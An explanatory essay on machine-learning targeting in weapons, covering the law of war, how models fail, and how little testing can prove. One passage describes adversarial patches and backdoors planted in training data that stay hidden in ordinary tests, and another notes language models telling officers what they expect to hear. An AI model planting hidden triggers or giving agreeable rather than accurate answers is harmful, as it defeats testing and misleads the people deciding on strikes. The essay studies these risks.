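# Human monitoring and testing as safeguards for machine-learning weapons

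## Machine-learning weapons and the two safeguards

Machine-learning weapons are military systems that rely on a targeting model, a machine-learning model that classifies objects or people as targets. Engineers train the model on examples, such as labelled images or recorded signals, instead of writing rules for telling a tank from a tractor. Whatever rules it learns are spread across its numerical parameters. Some of these weapons then fire or detonate with no further human action. Others make recommendations to a person, who decides whether to attack.

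Every machine-learning model makes mistakes, and a mistake by a weapon can kill people nobody meant to attack. Armed forces rely on two safeguards, testing and human supervision. Testing, which the military calls test and evaluation, measures how a system performs in the laboratory, in simulation and in field trials, before and after it enters service. Supervision ranges from a commander who approves each strike to an operator who stands ready to switch the system off.

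### Weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war, describes the mechanism as a kind of trigger in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, radar emissions or the like, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data or other information that the system treats as a target. So the person who activates the weapon knows what sort of thing it should hit, but not which one, or exactly when or where.

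A weapon can fit this description without machine learning, as a landmine does. A missile that steers itself to a ship picked out by an officer is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a person chose the ship. States have found it hard to agree even on this much. The expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss the subject, did not adopt a report with an agreed characterization of autonomous weapons until 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

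A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides whether to attack. The software has no physical effect of its own. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) writes that at least one human decision always comes between its output and any use of force. Sari finds that in current practice, the person sometimes makes a real decision and sometimes only confirms what is on the screen.

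Weapons and support software of these kinds existed before machine learning. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. During an engagement it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input, using criteria that people wrote down. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when it consisted largely of intricate decision trees, which an engineer can read. Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area until it detects a hostile air-defence radar and then dives on it. An engineer can read its stored library of radar signatures and list more or less everything that ought to set it off.

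Project Maven, a decision-support programme of the US Department of Defense, applies deep learning to drone video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects, and passes the results to human analysts. The SPICE-250, a weapon made by the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode in which it learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and then compares its camera images with them. The user sets a policy that determines whether it may attack a secondary target. Sari notes that such a weapon classifies by proxy features, which stand in for the features that matter legally. For example, it might respond to an arrangement of edges and shadows that the user hopes indicates a rocket launcher. Someone has to test the weapon to find out how well it identifies targets this way.

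Wood and colleagues warn against treating all these systems simply as "AI", since a criticism of one type may not apply to another. The warning applies to the safeguards too. The risk that a tired analyst will accept a bad recommendation is specific to decision support, since no analyst oversees a munition that has left its launcher and lost its radio link.

### One attack, from sensor to assessment

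Before an army searches for truck-mounted rocket launchers, for example, political leaders and commanders decide which classes of target it may attack. The army then collects sensor data. A drone films a road, a satellite photographs a depot, and a receiver picks up radio transmissions. People choose where to point the sensors and for how long, and a poor choice limits every later step.

At the classification stage, the targeting model takes in the images and gives each object a label and a score for how well the object fits that label. Objects that score above a threshold count as launchers. People choose the threshold, usually well beforehand. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer launchers but mistakes more objects such as ice-cream vans, Sari's example, for launchers.

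The next step is selection, the choice of which of these objects to attack. Under NATO's doctrine for planned attacks, staff list candidates and record what they know about each. Analysts check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date. A validation review determines whether the object is a lawful target and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack, and staff then rank the remaining targets against the commander's aims. A person can remove a wrong entry at any step. Software now helps with many of these steps, reportedly including the ranking, though Sari knows of no system that automates the whole process. For targets found too late for this process, crews follow a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess), and US doctrine accepts that they may then know less about what they are striking.

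After approval, and just before firing, the crew must obtain positive identification by confirming that the object in front of them is the one the review validated. With a decision-support system, a person therefore has at least two chances to catch the mistake about the ice-cream van, provided they look at something other than the model's output.

With an autonomous weapon, people still define the class of target, build the profile and set the threshold, but they approve the attack when they activate the weapon, before it has found a target. The weapon then selects a target when an object in the area matches the profile. No one reviews that object unless an operator is watching.

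Engagement is the release of force. Some attacks can still be stopped at this stage. Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar it is heading for goes silent, and an operator with a working link to a weapon may be able to call it off. The last stage is assessment, in which analysts, or the system itself in the case of Phalanx, establish what the strike did. Assessment comes too late to help anyone who was in the vehicle, but it is how a military learns that a selection was wrong, provided it identifies the vehicles it destroyed and doesn't just count them.

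People who write about supervision sort it by the supervisor's place in this sequence. A human in the loop must approve each attack, while a human on the loop watches and can stop one. If the supervisor does nothing, whether from distraction, uncertainty or a lost video feed, the attack goes ahead only if they are on the loop. A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition. Phalanx and similar defensive guns have a human on the loop, because a missile may arrive faster than anyone could approve a shot.

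Supervision of the second sort has so far taken place under easy conditions. The ICRC reports that operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and that militaries typically use these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, with more kinds of target, more offensive weapons and more machine learning. A good record with guns that shoot at missiles over open sea is therefore weak evidence that supervision would work for a weapon that targets trucks near a town.

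### The duties that the safeguards serve

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds people and states, not machines. Four of its rules matter most here, and much of their modern wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always passes that test. A civilian lorry used to carry troops passes it only while the army is using it, but looks the same once it is carrying civilians again. The ICRC similarly points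 out that, in sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may resemble one who is about to shoulder it. A targeting model can therefore classify an object's appearance correctly and still lead to an unlawful attack.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must therefore weigh two unlike things, harm and advantage, in a particular setting. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument published by the Lieber Institute, Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot do this. He sees two ways around the problem. The weapon can return control to a person, which takes time, or it can break off the attack whenever civilians or their property are at risk, which makes it much less useful to the military.

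Precautions in attack are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. The precaution that bears most directly on targeting models is verification, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to make sure that the target is a military objective. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information about the object, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether an object of that kind is a lawful target, and confirming that this particular object is of that kind.

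The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements, so a commander who activates a weapon that selects its own targets must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation. Sari replies that at activation there is no particular object to verify yet, so the machine must do part of the verification afterwards. He seems to be right about the sequence of events, but the ICRC's demand may still be the right one to make of a commander who cannot see what the weapon will find. On either view, the commander relies on prior knowledge of how the system behaves, and much of that knowledge has to come from testing.

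The remaining rule, which concerns the weapon rather than the attack, prohibits any weapon that its users cannot aim at a particular military target, or whose effects they cannot keep within the limits that the law sets. The ICRC argues that a weapon falls under this ban if its user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, since using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". It is most concerned about models that keep learning after activation. A model that finishes learning before the strike avoids that problem but may be just as hard to explain. The implications of this argument are disputed. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), while the ICRC wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

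### Unanticipated harm

Commanders accept some risk of error with any weapon. Unanticipated harm differs from this accepted risk because it results from a kind or rate of failure that those who fielded the system did not foresee. The two cases call for different remedies.

In the first example, everyone knows that the model makes a certain mistake but misjudges how often it will happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a trial a model flags 90 out of 100 military trucks and 1 out of 100 civilian trucks, so that one of its 91 selections is wrong. The army then uses the model along a road that carries 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones. If the model performs exactly as it did in the trial, it flags 9 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, and more than half of its selections are wrong. The testers had recorded this mistake, and its rate per civilian truck has not changed, but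 they misjudged the mix of traffic. A better trial would have caught the problem, and a supervisor who knew of it could have looked twice at every truck.

Failures that nobody imagined are harder to deal with, because no one designs trials for them or tells the supervisor to watch for them. The ICRC mentions unforeseen interactions between weapons, including the enemy's, and swarms that behave in ways no member would alone. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with jamming, decoys and coding errors.

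The distinction between the two cases is less firm than it seems, because it depends largely on how specifically one describes the failure. Any engineer would expect the weapon to sometimes mistake a civilian truck for a military one, but nobody might realize until after the strikes that it does so whenever a truck has a ladder on the roof.

Testers may find a failure of either kind before anyone uses the weapon. If they don't, a supervisor may notice the wrong selection in time to stop the attack. Otherwise the strike goes ahead. What should a military do with a system, and how should a treaty address it, when there is no good reason to expect either the testers or the supervisor to catch the failure?

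## How targeting models go wrong in ways nobody foresaw

Failures that surprise a targeting model's designers usually come from how the model learned. It derives its target profile from labelled examples, so the designers find out what that profile is mostly by watching how the model behaves.

### How a model learns a target profile

Engineers begin with images in which people have marked and named the objects. Thousands of people labelled data for Project Maven, according to a speaker in the Bloomberg podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project*. Wikipedia's article *Project Maven* puts the training set at at least 4 million images of warships and other military objects.

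A computer stores each image as a grid of numbers. The model combines these numbers with its parameters, which may number many millions, and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each possible label. At the start of training the parameters are random and the scores are useless. The training software compares the scores with the label a person gave the image and computes a penalty, commonly −ln *p*, where *p* is the score for the correct label. A score of 0.9 for the correct label gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The software then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection of images until the penalty stops falling.

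This procedure doesn't take into account why a score matches a label, so any pattern in the training images that predicts the labels will lower the penalty, whether it is the launch tube or the mud around the wheels. The procedure also doesn't directly constrain the scores for images unlike those in the collection.

Engineers test the model on labelled images held back from training. But these images come from the same collection as the training images and share its peculiarities, so a model that relies on the mud in them will pass.

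### Distribution shift and misplaced confidence

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) reports a small example described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force. An experimental recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. On data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25% of the time, a weakness that tests with the slanted view alone would not have revealed. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear from Simpson's account which change caused the drop.

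Simpson worried more about the program's confidence, which was about 90%. An analyst who took that number at face value would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, when in fact three in four were. The mismatch arises because many classifiers convert their raw outputs into scores that add up to 1 across the labels they have. A model with labels for launcher, tank and lorry must divide that 1 among the three even when the picture shows a combine harvester, and one label may receive nearly all of it. Engineers can calibrate the scores by adjusting them so that about nine in ten of the objects scored 0.9 are labelled correctly. But they can only do this with the data they have, so the calibration can fail at the same time as the classification. A high confidence threshold is then a poor defence, because the wrong answers exceed it too.

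Repeated testing can itself cause unforeseen failures. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. Each time engineers tune it to do better in the tests, they fit it more closely to European conditions. Its performance in the tropics may decline, even though its training data included the tropics, and nobody notices because nobody tests it there.

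When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Project Maven's models were at first not suited to Ukraine, snow or tanks, as the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains in the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). US staff collected more satellite images and pressed their contractors to retrain the models overnight, but snow remained a difficulty. According to figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that the Kyiv Independent repeats, soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, Maven about 60% of the time, and Maven in snow 30% of the time. Snow is common in Ukraine, so anyone could have predicted that it would matter, but it would have been much harder to predict that it would halve Maven's rate of correct identification.

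### Missing data and unequal errors

If a driverless-car company's model does badly in some condition, the company can send out cars to film more of that condition. An air force cannot send photographers to walk around Chinese or Russian missile launchers, as Defense One points out, and it may have plenty of overhead footage but almost nothing from other angles. Routine procedures can also leave gaps in the data. When Maven's staff tried to build a model for hunting submarines, they discovered that the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026).

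Engineers often fill gaps in training data with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. This helps with conditions the engineers anticipate, such as a known launcher seen from a new angle, but less with unforeseen ones, because nobody asks the software to generate them.

Gaps in the data also lead to bias, which here means that a model makes errors at different rates for different groups or in different places. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers try a model on 10,000 civilians, of whom 9,000 live in towns and 1,000 are herders. Many of the herders carry rifles to protect their animals. The model wrongly marks 1% of the townspeople (90 people) and 20% of the herders (200 people) as targets. Its overall error rate is 2.9%, which a commander might accept. That average is correct for a population that is nine-tenths urban, but if the army then uses the model in a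 district where everyone herds animals, the error rate is 20%.

Testers find a difference in how a model performs across groups of people only if they break the results down by group. To do that, they must think of the group beforehand and have enough examples of it. The people least represented in the training data are likely to be scarce in the test data as well.

*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), an article on the ICRC's law blog, warns that a system might single out members of particular ethnic groups or treat all civilian men as combatants. Neither bias requires anyone to be prejudiced. If nearly all the people labelled as combatants are men, while those labelled as civilians include women and children, then giving every man a higher combatant score lowers the model's average penalty in training. Even if the engineers never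 gave the model a category for sex, it can use clothing, build and gait in the images as proxies.

### Labels for what no sensor can measure

No sensor can record membership of an armed group the way a camera records the shape of a truck, so a model meant to find members has to rely on things that tend to accompany membership, such as the numbers a phone calls, how often its owner changes SIM cards and where the phone is at night. Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, is the best-known system of this type.

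The labels are also substitutes, because engineers have no list of true members to train on and instead use people whom an intelligence service already believes to be members. The model therefore measures how closely a person's records resemble those of the people on that list. A doctor, a taxi driver or a member's brother may have very similar records. Viveros Álvarez gives the example of someone who merely went to the same school as a known commander or shares an acquaintance with him.

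Designers who test the model against the same list will not see this failure. The test will count the model as correct when it marks a commander's cousin whom the service listed by mistake, and also when it misses a commander who avoids phones and whom the service never discovered.

Testers know the correct answers only in artificial settings. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a trial in which language models read simulated social-media posts from two fictional protest movements and sorted the people behind the accounts into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, took about 11 minutes over a typical batch, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. The researchers could grade the answers because software had invented the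 people. A military that runs such a model on a real town gets results just as quickly but has no answer key to check them against.

A model can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is inside. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 US raid in Syria that targeted the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor says that they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

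### When targets are rare

In the example of trucks on a civilian road, most of the selections were wrong because real targets were rare. This effect is much stronger when a model screens a population.

A hypothetical territory has 2,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 10,000 are combatants. A model correctly marks 90% of the combatants and wrongly marks 10% of everyone else as combatants. Its list therefore contains 9,000 combatants and 199,000 other people, so about 4% of the 208,000 people on it are combatants.

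In general, if a share *b* of the population are combatants, and the model marks a share *r* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, the proportion of marked people who are combatants is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is 0.005, and this small value affects the result most. With *r* unchanged, at least half of the marked people would be combatants only if the model wrongly marked no more than about 0.45% of civilians. For nine in ten to be combatants, the limit is about 0.05%, or one civilian in 2,000.

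Designers can overlook this because they seldom train or test on populations in which targets are so rare. In a test with 1,000 combatants and 1,000 civilians, the same model classifies 900 of each correctly, so its reported accuracy is 90%. Its accuracy in the territory is also 90%, since it classifies 1,800,000 of the 2,000,000 people correctly. A model that marked nobody would score 99.5%. Accuracy is therefore close to useless when targets are rare. A commander needs to know what share of the marked people or objects are real targets.

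The calculation is unfavorable to the model in one respect, because an army can first use other intelligence to narrow the search. If it used the model in a camp where one in five people is a combatant, about 69% of the people marked would be combatants. But most of the improvement would come from the earlier intelligence, and the result would be only as good as the reasons for picking that camp.

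### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the designers meant the model to learn. If analysts photographed most launchers in earth-walled firing positions, the walls predict the label about as well as the launcher does. A model that relies on the walls would label a farm lorry parked behind an earth bank as a launcher. The truck with a ladder on its roof, from the discussion of unanticipated harm, could also be misidentified because of a shortcut. Designers rarely anticipate a shortcut because it works on the images held back for testing, and because people looking at the same pictures ignore the background without noticing.

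Viveros Álvarez warns that after fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, the system could treat all ambulances or school buses as legitimate targets. A single image among millions would probably not have that effect. The error is more plausible if analysts labelled ambulances only when they had some reason to look at one, because the training set would then contain few examples of ambulances in normal use.

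In tests, general-purpose models, which nobody built for targeting, have wrongly marked protected people and objects as targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) asked such models to mark targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated, and in real satellite images of Minab in Iran. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). In the drone images, the models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In the satellite images, many marked an elementary school beside a military complex. The United States had bombed the school in February 2026.

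The neighbouring complex may have acted as a shortcut, but a school is also hard to recognize from above. The tests show that these errors occur readily. Their rate in a working military system is unknown because Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy.

### Deception

An enemy who learns or guesses what a model relies on can exploit it. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to AI analysis of satellite images, cites studies of how to do this. Some cover patches, printed patterns that stop a detector from recognizing an object in an aerial image. Others cover backdoors, which an attacker creates by tampering with the training data so that a chosen pattern later causes a chosen mistake. A backdoored model can behave normally on every ordinary test image, so its owners have little reason to suspect it.

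Cruder methods also work. Drones that the US company Ornadyne built to look like birds evaded detection at an Air Force technology exercise (Nieberg 2026, *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection*). Anthropic measured the effect of paint and decoys in a simulation where AI models wrote the software that steers a small attack drone. The simulation marked the target vehicle in the first camera frame, and the software had to follow it from there. With software from the best model, Opus 5, the drone hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a car moving at road speed on 47%. Roadside clutter and changes of speed lowered that to 30%, and a drab colour lowered it to 8%. When the car was camouflaged, dodged or stood among decoys, no model's software could hit it consistently.

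That simulation tested whether software could keep tracking a target that someone else had chosen, which is easier than choosing one. The steep decline still matters for targeting models because an enemy can choose the conditions. An error rate measured in a trial depends on the mix of scenes in that trial. Once the enemy learns that drab paint works, it will use more of it, and the measured rate will no longer apply in the field.

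Countermeasures can endanger civilians. Suppose an army retrains its model to catch launchers disguised as removal vans. The new training images also make the model score real removal vans higher as possible launchers, and real vans vastly outnumber disguised ones. The designers would see the model get better at detecting the disguised launchers, but the new false alarms might appear only on civilian roads.

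### Errors that pass between systems

Targeting software increasingly consists of many linked parts. According to Manson, the Maven Smart System, which US commands use to view Maven's output, takes in about 179 streams of data. Even if each part works as its designers intended, the whole may produce an error that none of them tested for.

One danger is false confirmation. In the territory with 10,000 combatants, a second model with the same error rates might check the 208,000 people whom the first one marked. If the two models make their mistakes independently, both will mark 8,100 combatants and 19,900 other people, so the share of combatants rises from 4% to 29%. But if both models use the same phone records, the second may mark nearly the same people as the first. The share would then stay near 4%, even though each person's file would contain two matches. Neither design team would find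 this problem by testing only its own model.

Uncertainty can also be lost when one system passes its output to another. Suppose a detection model labels an object a launcher with a score of 0.55. A second program stores only the label, and a language model then writes a summary that mentions a launcher north of the depot. Accounts of the US war against Iran in 2026 differ on the role of language models in targeting. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says they identified and prioritized targets, and argues that the military adopted them far faster than anyone could test them. Manson told Bateman that the models did not find targets in imagery but sped up the steps towards a decision. Even in that lesser role, they can present an uncertain detection as fact.

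Manson adds that such models' answers tend to agree with the questioner, so an officer who asks whether a building is a command post may be more likely to get a yes. Users can instruct a model to check its answer before giving it. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her errors could be controlled fairly well. She thinks this claim needs continual testing.

Models may also be linked through their training data. Developers now use some models to generate the examples from which others learn, and Viveros Álvarez calls the result a black box within a black box. The second model learns a mistake made by the first as if it were correct, and the engineers who train the second may have no way to trace it.

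Interactions with the other side's systems are even harder to test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. If the neighbouring country has a similar system, each system reacts to the other's mistakes, and neither country can test that interaction in advance.

### Published accuracy figures

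Militaries publish few figures on how their targeting models perform, and those that exist are easy to misread. A week after Maven's first combat trials began, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, and that the special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it.

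The two figures could both be right. Suppose a model correctly labels 80 of the 100 vehicles in some footage but also labels 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong. Which figure matters depends on how the model is used. A model with many false alarms may still help an analyst who would otherwise miss things. During one raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had overlooked. For a weapon that attacks whatever the model marks, the figure that matters is the 56% of detections that are wrong.

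The Bloomberg figures on tanks leave the same gap, since a rate of correct identification does not show how many tractors the model also labels as tanks. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, somebody would have to discard 10,000 wrong detections over an area of 1,000 square kilometres, roughly 32 kilometres on each side.

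The data company Innodata published a test of nine general-purpose models, none specially trained for the task, on 300 satellite images of aircraft. The best model counted the aircraft with nearly 88% accuracy but sorted them into seven categories with only about 55% accuracy. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so the scores are out of date. The gap between the two scores is more instructive, because the legal status of a target often depends on what kind of object it is, not just on whether something is there.

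Public information about the Iran war is mostly numbers. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. If 1% of those 13,000 had been mistakes, whatever the cause, 130 strikes would have been wrong. Former officials cited by O'Connor say that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. This does not rule out targeting errors, because a model that labels a removal van a launcher is also performing as programmed.

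### Which failures better data and models reduce

Engineers have made progress against foreseeable kinds of distribution shift. The target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, according to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from a US policy organization. Maven's overnight retraining in 2022 shows how fast a team can now respond once it knows what is wrong. By May of that year a US Army corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, and Kraus reports a one-day record of 267. That figure measures output rather than accuracy, but the Ukrainians had evidently found the information useful enough to act on.

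Training data has grown too. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to train targeting models, as Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. This footage should cover most of the seasons, camera angles and vehicles of that war. It should also weaken many shortcuts, because a background feature that predicts the label in one village will not predict it in another. It will help less in a war in another landscape against different equipment. Stronger models also help. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 hit the parked car on 80% of launches and the weaker Sonnet 5 hit it on 5%.

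Progress has been slower on the weapons themselves. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones the Pentagon wanted it for. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but the effort to install them on many types of drone faltered because of late deliveries, trouble with technical integration and disputes with manufacturers, all of which money and time may solve.

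Other failures come from the task itself. More phone data will improve the estimate of who behaves like the people on an intelligence service's list, but it cannot show whether the list was right. An enemy will keep adapting throughout the war, so some of the model's inputs will always be newer than its training data. A better model can wrongly mark fewer civilians, but where targets are rare, most of its selections will still be wrong unless it is extremely accurate.

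An army can sometimes change the task instead. Manson says US planners expect to tolerate more errors at sea. They argue that commercial ships and small civilian boats will have had time to leave a declared war zone, so nearly everything left there will be hostile. If civilian vessels do leave, even a model that can't distinguish between ships will mostly select enemy ones. Few armies can empty a city this way, and a model with the same error rates would select far more civilians there.

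## What testing before and during use can show

To find out how a targeting model behaves, testers have to give it inputs, record its outputs, and infer from this sample how it will treat other inputs. In ordinary software, an engineer who finds a fault can usually trace it to particular lines of code and correct them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing recognition systems, explains why this fails with learned models. A wrong answer does not show where in the network the calculation went wrong, so engineers cannot adjust the parameters to remove that one error. They can retrain the model, but then somebody must test the new model. Testing therefore mainly provides an estimate of how often the system fails under test conditions.

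### From stored images to exercises with troops

The cheapest tests use stored images and recordings that people have already labelled. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Developers may see the images used for training, tuning and routine checks, but testers keep a separate set that developers may not see. None of its images may appear in the other sets, and some must differ in kind from the training data so that testers can see how well the model performs in new conditions.

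Testers can run a model on a huge number of stored images in a day and break down the results by weather, viewing angle or vehicle type. But stored images don't change in response to the model's decisions, as the view from a moving weapon's camera does. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on Pentagon testing by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns more generally that technical scores may not correspond to performance on operations.

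In simulation, testers connect the weapon's software to a virtual battlefield where it can steer, search and attack. They can rerun one engagement thousands of times with different weather or traffic and study events too dangerous to stage, such as a loss of radio contact over a crowded town.

In adversarial testing, a team tries to make the system fail, for instance by deceiving the model or tampering with its data. If the team succeeds even once, it has shown that the system can fail, but not how often it will. A team that finds no failures may only have lacked time or imagination. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence laboratory, advises that testers who find no negative evidence "probably haven't looked hard enough".

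Experts can also look for failures on paper. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a method in which they map which person or component controls what, then consider what would happen if each command came too early, too late, in the wrong order or not at all. After an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network had gone through the mandatory safety processes, a team applied this method and found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for passing control between the human and the machine. The team made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

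Field trials add real sensors, dust, vibration and the processor that the weapon will carry. Engineers may have had to compress the model to run it on that processor. These trials are expensive, and a programme may get only a few live shots. FlightGlobal reports that the US military test-fired a new radar-hunting missile, the AARGM-ER, three times in fiscal year 2025, and that only one test succeeded, though it does not describe the missile as a machine-learning weapon. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that a system can pass trials of how well its parts work together while its model's weaknesses go unnoticed.

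In operational testing, the intended users operate the system under conditions meant to resemble combat. The Department of Defense manual requires evaluators to consider whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they recognize and react to unexpected behaviour, neither of which any earlier stage can show. But the users know they are in an exercise, role-players stand in for the enemy, and a rare failure will probably not happen during a two-week event. Testers can plant failures, though only ones they have thought of. Operational testing may also come late. According to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon's test office expects to start it for the AARGM-ER only after the missile has reached initial operational capability.

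After an update, testers rerun old tests to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Learned models need this even when the update looks minor, because retraining can change every parameter. Training is also partly random, so training twice on the same images can produce two different models. Rerunning the old tests will reveal earlier errors that have returned, but it will miss new ones in conditions the tests never covered.

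### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, which means that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

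*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death.

| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
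| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A weapon that fails more than half the time can still fire perfectly three times in a row. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the results show only that the rate is below about 1.6 in 1,000. Even a weapon that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Managers therefore have a reason to settle for fewer trials or a looser standard.

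Testers must also measure the model's error rate on civilians separately. In the earlier example of a territory with few combatants, the model could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 2,000 for its list to be nine-tenths correct. Demonstrating that would take about 6,000 trials on civilians without an error, and trials on combatants would not count toward that total.

The independence of test results is often doubtful. If testers film 30 lorries and score 100 frames of each, they have 3,000 results. But a model that recognizes a lorry in one frame will nearly always recognize it in the next, so the 3,000 results provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and describes a similar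 problem with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a chain of steps. An early error affects the later steps, so calculations that treat these errors as independent understate the uncertainty.

The same dependence makes failures worse in the field. IDA, a US defence research institute, notes that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. A hundred copies of one weapon may all attack an unfamiliar vehicle, whereas a hundred soldiers will make different mistakes about it.

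### Conditions that nobody tested

These bounds hold only for conditions like those in the tests. Let *q* be the share of real encounters that are of an untested kind. A clean record limits the failure rate in the familiar encounters to about 3/*n*, but sets no limit in the others, where the rate could be as high as 100%. The most that the tests can guarantee is that the overall rate is no higher than about

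(1 − *q*)(3/*n*) + *q*.

If 3,000 trials produce no failures and one encounter in five is of an untested kind, this comes to 0.08% plus 20%, or about 20%. Increasing the number of failure-free trials to 3 million still leaves it at about 20%.

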